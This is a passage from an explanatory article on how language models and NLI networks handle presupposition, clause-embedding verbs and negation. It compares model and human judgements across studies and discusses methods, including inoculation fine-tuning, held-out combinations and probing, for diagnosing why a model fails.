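Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "know", 0.5 for "think" and 0 for the plain question, α is 1, and an embedded clause has a cost of 0.69. We leave out the two questions with "not". A speaker with a belief of 0.9 scores "know" at 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, "think" at 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the plain question at 1, so she uses "know" 56% of the time. A speaker with a belief of 0.6 cannot use "know" and uses the other two equally often. Hearing "know" therefore suggests a belief of about 0.9, and hearing "think" one of about 0.7.

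To finish the example, we set q to 0.7 for "know" and 0.2 for "think", and scale each half of step 3 so that its probabilities add up to one. The prior is 0.7 if Julian is Cuban and 0.2 if he is German.

| | Cuban | German | Effect of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 | 0.15 |
| think | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 | 0.40 |

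The fact matters more under "think" because the verb gives less information about what the speaker believes. People show the same asymmetry. In *Towards a computational account of projection inferences in clause-embedding predicates*, Pan and Degen (2023) asked 345 people what the speaker believed, and prior beliefs affected the answers more under "think" than under "know".

### Why the Bayesian model fitted better

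Pan and Bergen restricted this comparison to "know" and "think", the only verbs the Bayesian model covers. For each model, they fitted a regression that predicts people's certainty ratings from the model's ratings, and compared the regressions by the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters in the regression and L is the probability it gives to the human data, so a lower score is better. The Bayesian model scored 222, GPT-4 309, GPT-4o 342 and GPT-3.5-turbo 380. Adding the Bayesian predictions improved the regression for every GPT model, but adding a GPT model's ratings to the Bayesian regression did not improve it. Pan and Bergen conclude that human-like projection might require explicit representations of belief.

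The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the scores suggest. Pan had set the Bayesian model's three free parameters (α and the two costs) using human ratings that Pan and Degen collected for the same two verbs and 18 of the 20 clauses. The model also took its priors from human ratings, whereas the GPT models received no human ratings and had to supply their own priors. The AIC does not penalise the Bayesian model for its three fitted parameters, because k counts only the parameters of the regression.

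The regression also rescales each model's predictions, so a model that is consistently too high loses nothing. Pan and Bergen's separate analyses of the two verbs give these average ratings, adjusted for prior belief:

| | know | think | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian model | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
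| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The Bayesian model overestimates "think" by almost as much as GPT-4 underestimates it, and GPT-4 matches people on "know". The Bayesian model's advantage seems to come from how its ratings vary with the prior, which its third step computes from human data. A formula with an average for each verb and a slope for the prior would use the same information without representing anyone's beliefs. Pan and Bergen did not include one, so we can't tell how much the reasoning about speakers contributes. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on this particular Bayesian model and on the prompt they chose.

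### Agreement across three annotated datasets

*Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) compares six open models with the published human judgements in NOPE, the CommitmentBank and the that-clause sentences of MegaVeridicality. For the last two, it computes the rank correlation between a model's answers and the human ratings. The table gives these correlations for the plainest prompt and for a prompt with a few worked examples. For the CommitmentBank, the second prompt also included the preceding text.

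| Model | CommitmentBank, plain | CommitmentBank, examples and context | MegaVeridicality, plain | MegaVeridicality, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Mixtral | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

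The examples made the biggest difference on the bleached sentences. Atwell and colleagues suggest that models avoid definite answers about "a particular thing" until the examples show that such answers are allowed. A few examples cannot teach a model hundreds of verbs, so Mixtral must already have contained much of the information behind its gain from 0.07 to 0.57. A tester using only the plain prompt would have concluded that it contained almost no information about these verbs.

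Agreement also varied with genre. For Llama 3.1, the correlation on the CommitmentBank was 0.64 for newspaper passages and 0.76 for both fiction and telephone conversations. All six models agreed with people less on verbs traditionally classed as factive than on other verbs, though the gap ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.2 to 0.21 for Mixtral. Both differences could partly reflect the mix of verbs. Conversations contain many sentences with "I don't think that ...", most of which even BERT got right. Atwell and colleagues do not report how well people agreed with one another within each group, so newspaper passages and factive verbs may be harder for people too.

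On NOPE, the models chose among three labels, and Atwell and colleagues scored them by F1. The best average was only 0.52. Four of the six models did best on clause-embedding verbs, with F1 scores up to 0.62, while scores on clefts such as "It was Mary who left" were between 0.32 and 0.40. In the original NOPE study, by contrast, clefts were among the fine-tuned networks' best categories and clause-embedding verbs among their worst. Which expressions are hard therefore depends on the model and its training as well as on the language.

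Atwell and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on MegaVeridicality sentences after replacing "Someone" with "A man" or "A woman". The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.43 with "Someone" to 0.14 with "A man" and 0.10 with "A woman". They emphasise the difference between men and women, but the fall from "Someone" to "A man" is far larger. People had rated only the sentences with "Someone", but it seems unlikely that their ratings would have changed so much.

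### Human baselines for every environment

In *PROPRES*, Asami and Sugawara (2023) tested whether a presupposition projects equally well from a negated sentence, a question, an if-clause and a sentence with "might", as researchers often assume. Their dataset of 12,000 premise-hypothesis pairs combines six types of presupposition trigger with these four environments and a plain affirmative sentence. They collected human labels for 600 of the pairs, with an average of 57 labels per pair. They also tested several models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, of which DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, did best.

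The share of human answers that treated the presupposition as true ranged from about 55% to nearly 100%. For temporal clauses, as in "Tom might sing after reading", people inferred that Tom read in 55% of answers under "might", but in 80% on average in the other three environments. For comparatives such as "sing better than Tom", the rate was 57% under "might" and 93% elsewhere. A tester who applied ratings of negated sentences to sentences with "might" would therefore have marked a model wrong even if it matched human judgements perfectly.

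DeBERTa differed from people in both directions.

| Premise | Inference | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man did not hurt others seriously | he hurt others | 58% | 9% |
| If the man had hurt others seriously, ... | he hurt others | 62% | 14% |
| The man did not shed tears again | he had shed tears before | 76% | 95% |

Some of the human uncertainty arises because people read the sentences without hearing them. The first premise suggests more strongly that the man hurt others when the stress is on "seriously" than when it is on "man". The third premise can also mean that he had refrained from crying before. A single label for each pair would have hidden these differences and made DeBERTa's greater certainty about "again" look correct, even though people were less sure.

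Asami and Sugawara did not score DeBERTa on questions or on sentences with "might", because it failed their controls for both. In one control, the expected label was "neutral" because a sentence such as "The doctor might cut the tree again" leaves open whether the doctor cut it again. DeBERTa gave that label to only 17% of such pairs. People gave it to only 48%, which is another reason not to assume that the expected label matches human judgement.

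A model's graded judgements can look plausible but are hard to interpret without human ratings. In *There is No Spoon*, Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster tested whether models infer that the things a sentence mentions exist. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did so in 82% of cases for real beings such as students and 69% for fictional ones such as unicorns. Linguistic theory predicts a gap in this direction but not its size, so the result cannot show whether people would infer the existence of fictional beings more often than the model does. Wörgötter and colleagues list the lack of human data as a limitation.

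### The proviso problem

Conditionals raise a further difficulty, because the presuppositions that linguistic theories predict for some of them differ from those that ordinary readers infer. In "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the phrase "his wife" presupposes that Theo has a wife. Readers conclude from the whole sentence that he has one, but several influential theories predict only a conditional presupposition, that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. The question of why readers draw the stronger conclusion is known as the proviso problem.

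Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, turned this into an inference task with two sets of labels. The inference that Theo has a wife is labelled "entailment" in the human set and "neutral" in the theoretical set. On 900 original pairs, RoBERTa and DeBERTa always matched the human labels and never the theoretical ones.

That result alone does not show that the models interpret conditionals as people do. All 900 pairs have the human label "entailment", so a model that always gave that answer would get the same score. The more informative test changed the phrase that triggers the presupposition. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" leaves open whether Nadia has watched Star Wars. After fine-tuning on similar conditionals, all four models tested still answered "entailment" to more than 96% of such changed pairs with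 "again". They did better on changed possessives, though results varied widely by model.

One linguist checked the labels for the changed sentences, but no group of readers rated them. This hardly matters for the Titanic and Star Wars examples. It matters more for "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his garment". The dataset treats this sentence as no evidence that Matt has a wetsuit, but some readers might well assume that the garment is a wetsuit. The four models were also small, and the largest language models had only a billion parameters.

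### Ratings and reasoning about conditionals

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used ratings instead of labels and included larger models. Its 90 conditionals vary in how common the possession mentioned is and how relevant the if-clause is to it. The if-clause is relevant in "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" and irrelevant in "If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit." Before writing the final items, the researchers had 30 people rate how likely the possessions were.

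In the main study, 120 people rated from 0 to 7 how likely it was that a given person had a given thing. Half of the participants also read a short description of the person, such as "Jack is from Ottawa". GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B rated the same items after reasoning step by step, but the human participants were not asked to write out their reasoning.

The researchers then had another model, Claude Haiku, score the models' written reasoning using a checklist of yes/no questions based on linguistic theory. The checklist had 52 questions for items without a description and 59 for items with one, including whether the model identified the phrase that triggers the presupposition and whether its rating fitted its reasoning. On a sample of 36 responses, Claude Haiku agreed with two human linguists 79% of the time, while the linguists agreed with each other 89% of the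 time.

The table shows results for items with a description, except for the mean absolute error, which covers both conditions. The human averages are calculated from the published regression, with equal weight on common, less common and rare possessions.

| | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant | Rank correlation with people | Mean absolute error | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
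| People | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.30 | 1.14 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 0.26 | 1.90 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.2 | not significant | 1.34 | 63% |

The two models whose ratings fitted people's best had the worst scores for reasoning. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models reach human-like ratings through associations, such as the one between scuba divers and wetsuits, without working out what the conditional presupposes. They acknowledge that the larger models may only be better at writing explanations, since a written chain of reasoning need not describe how a model reached its answer.

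Another explanation is that the checklist and the human ratings measure different things. According to the account that motivated the experiment, a listener takes the presupposition to hold only if the if-clause is true when the if-clause makes it much more likely, and otherwise takes it to be true in general. The sentence about coffee should then be better evidence that the person has a wetsuit than the one about scuba diving. GPT-5's and Gemini's ratings followed this pattern, rising as the if-clause became less relevant, whereas people's ratings fell. For rare possessions with an irrelevant if-clause, people's average rating was only 3.7 out of 7, although the speaker had mentioned, for example, "her wetsuit". Azin and colleagues fault GPT-5 for giving both wetsuit sentences a 6, but its rating of the coffee sentence is close to what a linguist would expect.

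Even the best fit was modest, with a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranks. The mean absolute errors are not impressive either, because the mean human ratings for the nine combinations of relevance and rarity all lie between 3.7 and 5.4. A program that always answered 4.8 would differ from these means by about half a point on average, though it would be further from the ratings of single items.

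The effect of the short descriptions on reasoning is unclear. According to the paper's text, they generally improved checklist scores, but in its table the totals fall by 7 to 12 points. One reason for the drop is that the checklist for items with a description adds questions about using it, on which the models scored only 12% to 30%.

### When equal ratings come from different inferences

Agreement in ratings is weak evidence that a model draws the same inference as people, because different reasons can produce the same rating. A reader can rate it very likely that Jack has a wetsuit because the speaker said "his wetsuit" or because scuba divers usually own one, and the rating for that sentence does not show which reason she had.

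A control can separate the effect of the trigger from that of background knowledge. The tester removes the trigger and keeps everything else, as in "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will be tired", then asks again whether Jack has a wetsuit. The difference between the two ratings estimates what "his wetsuit" contributed. For clause-embedding verbs, the tester compares ratings for "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" and "Does Julian dance salsa?", giving the same fact about Julian with both. When Pan and Degen made this comparison with people, "know" raised the speaker's apparent belief by 0.34 relative to the plain question, and "think" lowered it by 0.13. If a model reproduced both shifts, and the smaller effect of the facts under "know", its ratings would be much harder to explain by background knowledge alone than if it only matched the average rating for "know".

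The agreement should also hold when the wording changes but the question stays the same. Pan and Bergen repeated their test with "Does Paul believe that ...?" in place of "Is Paul certain that ...?". The effect of the favourable fact rose from 0.18 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 0.20 to 0.46 for GPT-4o, but almost disappeared for GPT-4. "Believe" is weaker than "certain", so people's answers may change too. Pan and Bergen compared both sets of answers with the same human certainty ratings, so part of the mismatch in the second test could come from the question and not from the models.

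## Deciding what a failure shows

Suppose a model reads "Kim didn't neglect to lock the door" and answers that Kim did not lock it. The answer is wrong, but it doesn't show why the model failed. At least five explanations are possible, and each can be tested with a different experiment.

1. The training data lacked the pattern. "Neglect to" may hardly ever have occurred under negation in the text the model learned from. To test this, train the model on a few such sentences and test it on others.
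2. The model learned instances without the general rule. It may know what "didn't forget to" implies and be unable to extend this to "didn't neglect to". To test this, keep some combinations out of the training data and compare the result with a random split of the same data.
3. The model represents the information but does not use it. Its internal numbers may distinguish "neglect to" from "manage to" while its answer ignores the difference. To test this, decode the information, then remove it and see whether the answers change.
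4. The prompt or the output format got in the way. To test this, present the same items in several formats and compare the probabilities of the possible answers.
5. The human target is wrong. To test this, collect new judgements from people who see the items as the model sees them.

### Adding a few examples to the training data

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish a gap in the training data from a weakness of the model. The tester takes a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a challenge set, fine-tunes it on a small sample of the challenge set, and tests it again on unseen items from both.

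| Original test | Challenge test | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| stays high | rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| unchanged | unchanged | The model has a weakness that a little exposure does not repair |
| falls | may or may not rise | The two datasets conflict, for example in how often each label occurs |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" applied its method to two of the networks from the HANS study, ESIM and DA, both trained on MultiNLI. One challenge set added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true", which puts a negation into the hypothesis without changing its truth. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from the relevant set, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training data, ESIM closed over 90% of the performance gap on both sets and stayed accurate on MultiNLI. Neither network recovered much on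 hypotheses with misspelt words.

Liu and colleagues conclude that networks failed on the two sets with added phrases because of gaps in the training data that are easy to fill. This seems right, but every hypothesis in a set ends in the same phrase, so a network can recover by learning to ignore that phrase, without learning anything about "not" in general.

Liu and colleagues' own results on a set about numbers show that closing the gap may not mean a model has learned the skill being tested. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but it is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules get more than 80% of the items right. For example, 35% of the items have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those are neutral. ESIM's accuracy on MultiNLI also fell substantially, which is the third outcome in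 the table.

Examples added to inoculate a model against errors with clause-embedding verbs should have a mix of labels, because a model that sees only "didn't forget to" may learn to answer "entailment" after "not". The test should also include verbs that do not appear in the added examples. BERT improved greatly after training on part of MegaVeridicality2, but most test verbs also occurred in that part, so the gain does not distinguish a missing pattern from a missing rule.

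### Testing combinations that the training data left out

A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to new combinations of familiar parts. Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on verbs and on plain entailments, and it failed to do this with everyday sentences. They also ran a stricter version of the test, using sentences generated from a grammar and labelled by a theorem prover. "Jo knows that Ann or Bob left" does not entail that Bob left, even though "know" implies that its complement is true and the sentence contains the words "Bob left".

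The training data had 6,000 pairs that tested only the verb and 3,000 that tested only "and", "or" and "not". On unseen pairs of these two kinds, BERT scored 99.2% and 100%. The test then used 6,000 new pairs that combined the two kinds.

| Verb supports its complement | Complement entails the hypothesis | Right answer | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | entailed | 100% | 89.0% |
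| yes | no | not entailed | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| no | yes | not entailed | 99.4% | 93.4% |
| no | no | not entailed | 99.5% | 92.1% |

BERT's overall accuracy of 75.7% may not show partial success, because a rule that looks only at the verb is right in three of the four rows and would score 75%.

Two further checks used the everyday sentences, where BERT had scored 8.9% in the difficult row. Replacing "Someone" with forty main clauses that sound more natural, such as "Some economists", lowered the score to 2.3%. Giving 10% of the verb pairs the wrong label, so that the verb no longer predicted the answer perfectly, raised the score only to 17.9%. So the failure does not depend on the artificial sentence frame or on perfectly consistent labels.

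Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised BERT's score in the difficult row of the generated sentences to 60.5%. Yanaka and colleagues found from the errors that models trained this way tended to answer "not entailed" whenever either sentence contained a negation. That shortcut helps little with everyday sentences, where BERT scored only 22.3%.

A low score on unseen combinations could also mean that the items are too hard for the network. In SETI, Fu and Frank checked for this by pooling the training and test items, splitting them again at random and retraining the models. On the random splits, all six models scored close to 100% in most of the seven settings and above 80% in the others. The networks could learn the items, so the drop to about 50% in the hardest setting came from what the training data left out.

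In one of their settings, the training data contained all four rows of the table above, but verbs like "realize" occurred only with word substitutions ("boy" becomes "kid"), and verbs like "hope" only with changes from active to passive. The test swapped these pairings, and the models did about as well as on the random split. In a harder setting, two of the four rows were missing from training. The models could thus handle new pairings of familiar parts, but only when they had been trained on each type of verb with each type of hypothesis. BERT's errors with "misled to" are similar, since its training data contained the verb but never with a true complement.

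Leaving a combination out of training does not guarantee a good test. In one SETI setting, verbs like "hope" occurred in training only in pairs labelled "not entailed", and all the test pairs with these verbs had that label too. The models scored 100%, which Fu and Frank attribute to superficial cues.

The same caution applies to the quick recoveries in SETI. Most models improved sharply after about as many examples as there were missing combinations (four, two or one, depending on the setting). This suggests a data gap that inoculation closes. But in the setting with two missing combinations, every right answer was "not entailed", so a model that had merely learned to prefer that label would also have improved. Only a new test on the original combinations could rule this out.

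### What a probing classifier can show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence, such as whether the embedding verb is veridical, from a model's internal vector for that sentence. Jiang and de Marneffe trained one on BERT's frozen representations. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information can be decoded from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. The same is true of the canonical correlations in the 2018 study of recurrent networks.

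Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect tense in a network even when tense was no help in the task the network was trained on. They trained NLI models on a part of MultiNLI in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help to choose a label. They then trained probes to tell past from present. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for guessing. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, replacing them with random numbers lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

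A probe that recovers "refuse" from a model's vector for "refused to leave" is weak evidence about inference, because the word's own vector may supply the information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be in vectors that the probe did not receive. A more powerful probe has a different problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how much of its accuracy arises this way.

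To find out whether a model uses the information, the tester has to change it and watch the answers. If a linear probe separates two classes along a direction w of length 1, the tester can remove that direction from the model's vector h:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The rest of the model then computes its answer from h′. If removing the information changes the answers much more than removing a random direction does, the model was using it. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, call this removal "amnesic" probing and also tried the reverse, "mnestic" probing, which deletes everything except the directions the probe selected. In their NLI items, logic specifies how intermediate features determine the label, so they knew which removals should matter. Signatures also make this predictable, because the verb's signature and the matrix polarity together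 determine the strict label.

Such experiments have had mixed results. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, describes one in which using a probe to change a language model's internal vectors improved the model's predictions on examples testing subject-verb agreement, so the model used what the probe had found. In another, researchers removed features and concluded that probes do not always find what the model uses.

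### Negation: right answers and portable representations

A model can also give right answers without representing the rule behind them. Anyone who understands "Ann loves Bob" can also understand "Bob loves Ann", an ability called systematicity. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that systematicity is a property of representations and that behaviour alone cannot establish it. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested both behaviour and representations for negation, using 1,078 sentences from product and other reviews. It tested two small open models, GPT-J 6B from 2021 and Qwen3 4B.

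For the behavioural part, each prompt contained ten worked examples and no instructions. The model had to find the negation word or its scope, the part of the sentence that the negation affects. The scope task had four output formats.

| Task | Expected output | GPT-J 6B | Qwen3 4B | Simple heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | not | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope, copied out | not call customer service often | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
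| Scope, in brackets | I do not [call customer service often]. | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope, last word only | often | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Scope, as zeros and ones | a 1 for each token in the scope, otherwise 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Anyone who can copy out the scope of a negation can also name its last word, so Qwen3's fall from 76.0% to 32.6% is weak evidence about how well it handles negation. When the answer is only "often", the examples also fit many other tasks, so the model may not have worked out which one was intended. A tester who had used only the last format would have concluded that the model knew nothing about scope. Small changes in the wording of a question have similar effects on much stronger models.

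For the representational part, Yanaka and Yamamoto tried to pack the task that the ten examples demonstrate into a single vector:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples and record the outputs of the attention heads, the components that pass information between words, that most influence its success at the task.
2. Average each head's output over the prompts and add up the averages. The sum is the function vector, v.
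3. Give the model a new sentence without any examples and add v to its hidden state at one layer, so that h becomes h + v.
4. See whether the model now performs the task.

A variant, the task vector, replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it. The researchers scored only sentences that the model had got right when given ten examples. For finding the negation word, the best vectors restored about 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen3's. For finding its scope, the figure ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the format and the layer.

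The models had found the scope in all of these sentences, but the researchers could not extract a vector that made them do it again. They suggest that the models may not capture the concept of scope from the examples, or that one vector cannot easily trigger an answer of several words. The second explanation seems at least as likely for Qwen3, which copied out the scope correctly in three quarters of the sentences. The test also looks for only one kind of representation, and a model could store scope in another.

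### When the human target is wrong

A model is often said to fail when it scores below people, so an error in the human score can create or enlarge the apparent failure. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues gave seven models and 400 people short texts with a question about each. For example, after reading that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, they had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. People scored about 90%. The models as a group scored at chance, though GPT-4 reached 83%.

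In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the human part of the original study with 120 new participants. Half saw the text and question together, as in the original study, and half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The table also gives scores for one-word answers by two of the original models, from the preprint *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

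| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 90% |
| People, text and question together | 85.2% |
| People, question after the text | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon 180B | 76% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading a better test of ordinary comprehension, and on that version GPT-4 and Falcon beat people. But a model has access to the whole text while it answers, so people who can reread are the closer match, and GPT-4 is still four points behind them. The fall from 90% to 85.2% is also not fully explained. The original average included two very easy attention checks, but these made up only 5% of the trials and can account for less than one point of the fall.

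The evidence that the original study underestimated the models is stronger. Llama 2 70B's replies were right 66% of the time in the original study, but the researchers found that it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item. They also asked 350 people to judge 840 longer model-written answers. At least 80% of the judges accepted 191 answers that the original coders had marked wrong, and at least 80% rejected 54 that the coders had marked right. Correcting these would raise the models' average score on the longer answers by about 16 points. One answer marked wrong was that the text did not specify whether Molly hugged John, where the expected answer was "no".

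Some of the expected answers were doubtful too. About 40% of the items asked about actions that people usually return, such as kissing and hugging. The expected answer to "If Mary kissed Alice, was Mary kissed?" was "no", but people made more errors on these items, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. Inferring that Mary was kissed resembles the invited inference from "didn't refuse to". When people and models miss the same items, the tester should check the answer key before blaming the model.

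### From a failed test to "does not understand"

Researchers sometimes go further and conclude from a failed test that a model does not understand language. For clause-embedding verbs, the argument needs all of these premises:

1. The model gives wrong answers about what sentences such as "Kim didn't neglect to lock the door" entail.
2. People who understand the sentences give the expected answers under the same conditions.
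3. The model's errors come from how it handles the sentences, and neither the prompt nor the output format causes them.
4. The errors are general. They do not disappear after a few examples, and they are not confined to one dataset.
5. Whoever understands a sentence can say what it entails.

If all five premises hold, the model does not understand these sentences. Dentella and colleagues supported the first premise with repeated questions and the second with 400 participants. They conclude, more cautiously, that current models fall short of understanding language in a way that matches humans. But Llama 2's probabilities cast doubt on the third premise, and the perfect scores of newer models show that not all language models make these errors. The inoculation and SETI results show that the fourth premise can fail even when a model scores close to zero.

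The fifth premise is philosophical, and Westera and Boleda (2019) reject it for one kind of representation in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*. Distributional semantics represents a word by a vector that summarises the contexts in which people use it. Critics had objected that such vectors cannot account for entailment, and Westera and Boleda reply that the vectors should not have to. They argue that what an expression means outside any context must be common to all its uses. "Jack and Jill got married" usually conveys that they married each other, but a speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction, so "each other" is not part of what the expression means. On their view, only a speaker in a particular context makes a definite claim, and only a definite claim can be true or entail anything. Their view covers strict entailments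 too, so their "speaker meaning" is broader than Ross and Pavlick's.

The reply is a sound defence of word vectors but not of the models in these tests. Westera and Boleda limit their claim to vectors on their own, combined at most with simple arithmetic or a simple classifier, and say that a larger system containing them can be very successful. BERT and prompted language models are such systems. They take a whole premise as input and must predict what follows from it, which is the level at which Westera and Boleda locate entailment.

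Their view even gives a reason to expect the vectors to help, because they hold that a word's past uses constrain what a speaker can use it for now. Speakers use "manage to" for things that happened and "refuse to" for things that did not, so vectors that summarise use well should help the rest of the system tell the two apart. There is some evidence that text supplies this kind of information. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) could predict whether one sentence entails another, well above chance, from the probabilities that language models assign to sentences occurring together. The relation ran in the opposite direction to the one their theory predicted, which they attributed to people repeating themselves more than the theory assumed.

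*What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020) sets a higher standard than Westera and Boleda. It starts from the traditional view that someone who understands a language knows how to judge, in any situation, whether a sentence is true. A model that met this standard could also support logical reasoning, so failures of entailment would count directly against a model judged by it.

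Whether the fifth premise holds therefore depends on what "understand" means, which critics of language models disagree about. *The Singleton Fallacy* points out that some appeal to intuition without defining the word, while others define understanding as recovering the speaker's intent from an expression. By that definition, a model that calls "Ed did not refuse to participate" neutral may be failing to understand, because the speaker probably meant that Ed took part, though the same answer is correct on a strictly logical definition.

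### A diagnostic table and a worked case

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data lacked the pattern | Add about 100 examples with mixed labels, then test new items, other verbs and the original test | The gap closes and the original score holds | The examples share one phrase or one label |
| Instances without the rule | Leave combinations out of training and compare with a random split | High on the random split, low on the missing combinations | A shortcut happens to fit the missing combinations |
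| Represented but not used | Train a probe, then remove what it found | The probe succeeds, but removal barely changes the answers | The probe exploits noise, or the removal is incomplete |
| Prompt or format | Use several formats and compare answer probabilities | Scores vary widely with the format | One format favours the expected label |
| Wrong human target | Ask people again under the model's conditions | People miss the same items | People and the model err for different reasons |

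The human target and the format are worth checking first, because neither check requires training. In an invented example, a tester gives an open model 200 sentences such as "Kim didn't neglect to lock the door", 50 each with "forget to", "fail to", "neglect to" and "omit to". All four verbs have the signature −/+, so the right answer is always "entailment". The model gets 60 right, or 30%.

1. Target. Ten people label the same sentences with the same three labels. A majority chooses "entailment" for 186 of them, and the tester drops the other 14. The model is right on 58 of the 186 (31%), so the target was not the main problem.
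2. Format. Four wordings of the question and a comparison of label probabilities give scores between 28% and 37%. A better prompt will not close the gap.
3. Missing data. The tester fine-tunes the model on 100 sentences with "forget to" and "fail to", half of them negated. On new negated sentences with these two verbs, it now scores 94%. Its score on "didn't manage to" stays above 90%, so it has not simply learned to answer "entailment" after "not".
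4. General rule. On "didn't neglect to" and "didn't omit to", which were not in the added sentences, the model scores 41%, up from 27%. It already gets 96% of the affirmative sentences with these verbs right, so it knows that neglecting to do something means not doing it. When the tester instead trains it on examples of all four verbs, it scores 95% on each.
5. Unused information. From the model's internal vectors after the first round of fine-tuning, a probe detects "not" in 99% of sentences. A second probe learns from sentences with "forget to", "fail to" and "manage to" to predict whether the event happened. On "neglect to" and "omit to", affirmative and negated, it is right 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

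The training data lacked negated sentences with these verbs, and from the few that the tester added, the model learned about two verbs but not the signature they share. The model has learned what "neglect" means and detects "not", but it does not combine them for a verb that was never negated in its training data. The tester can be less sure that the model's internal vectors lack the combined information, since the second probe would miss it if the model stored it differently for different verbs.
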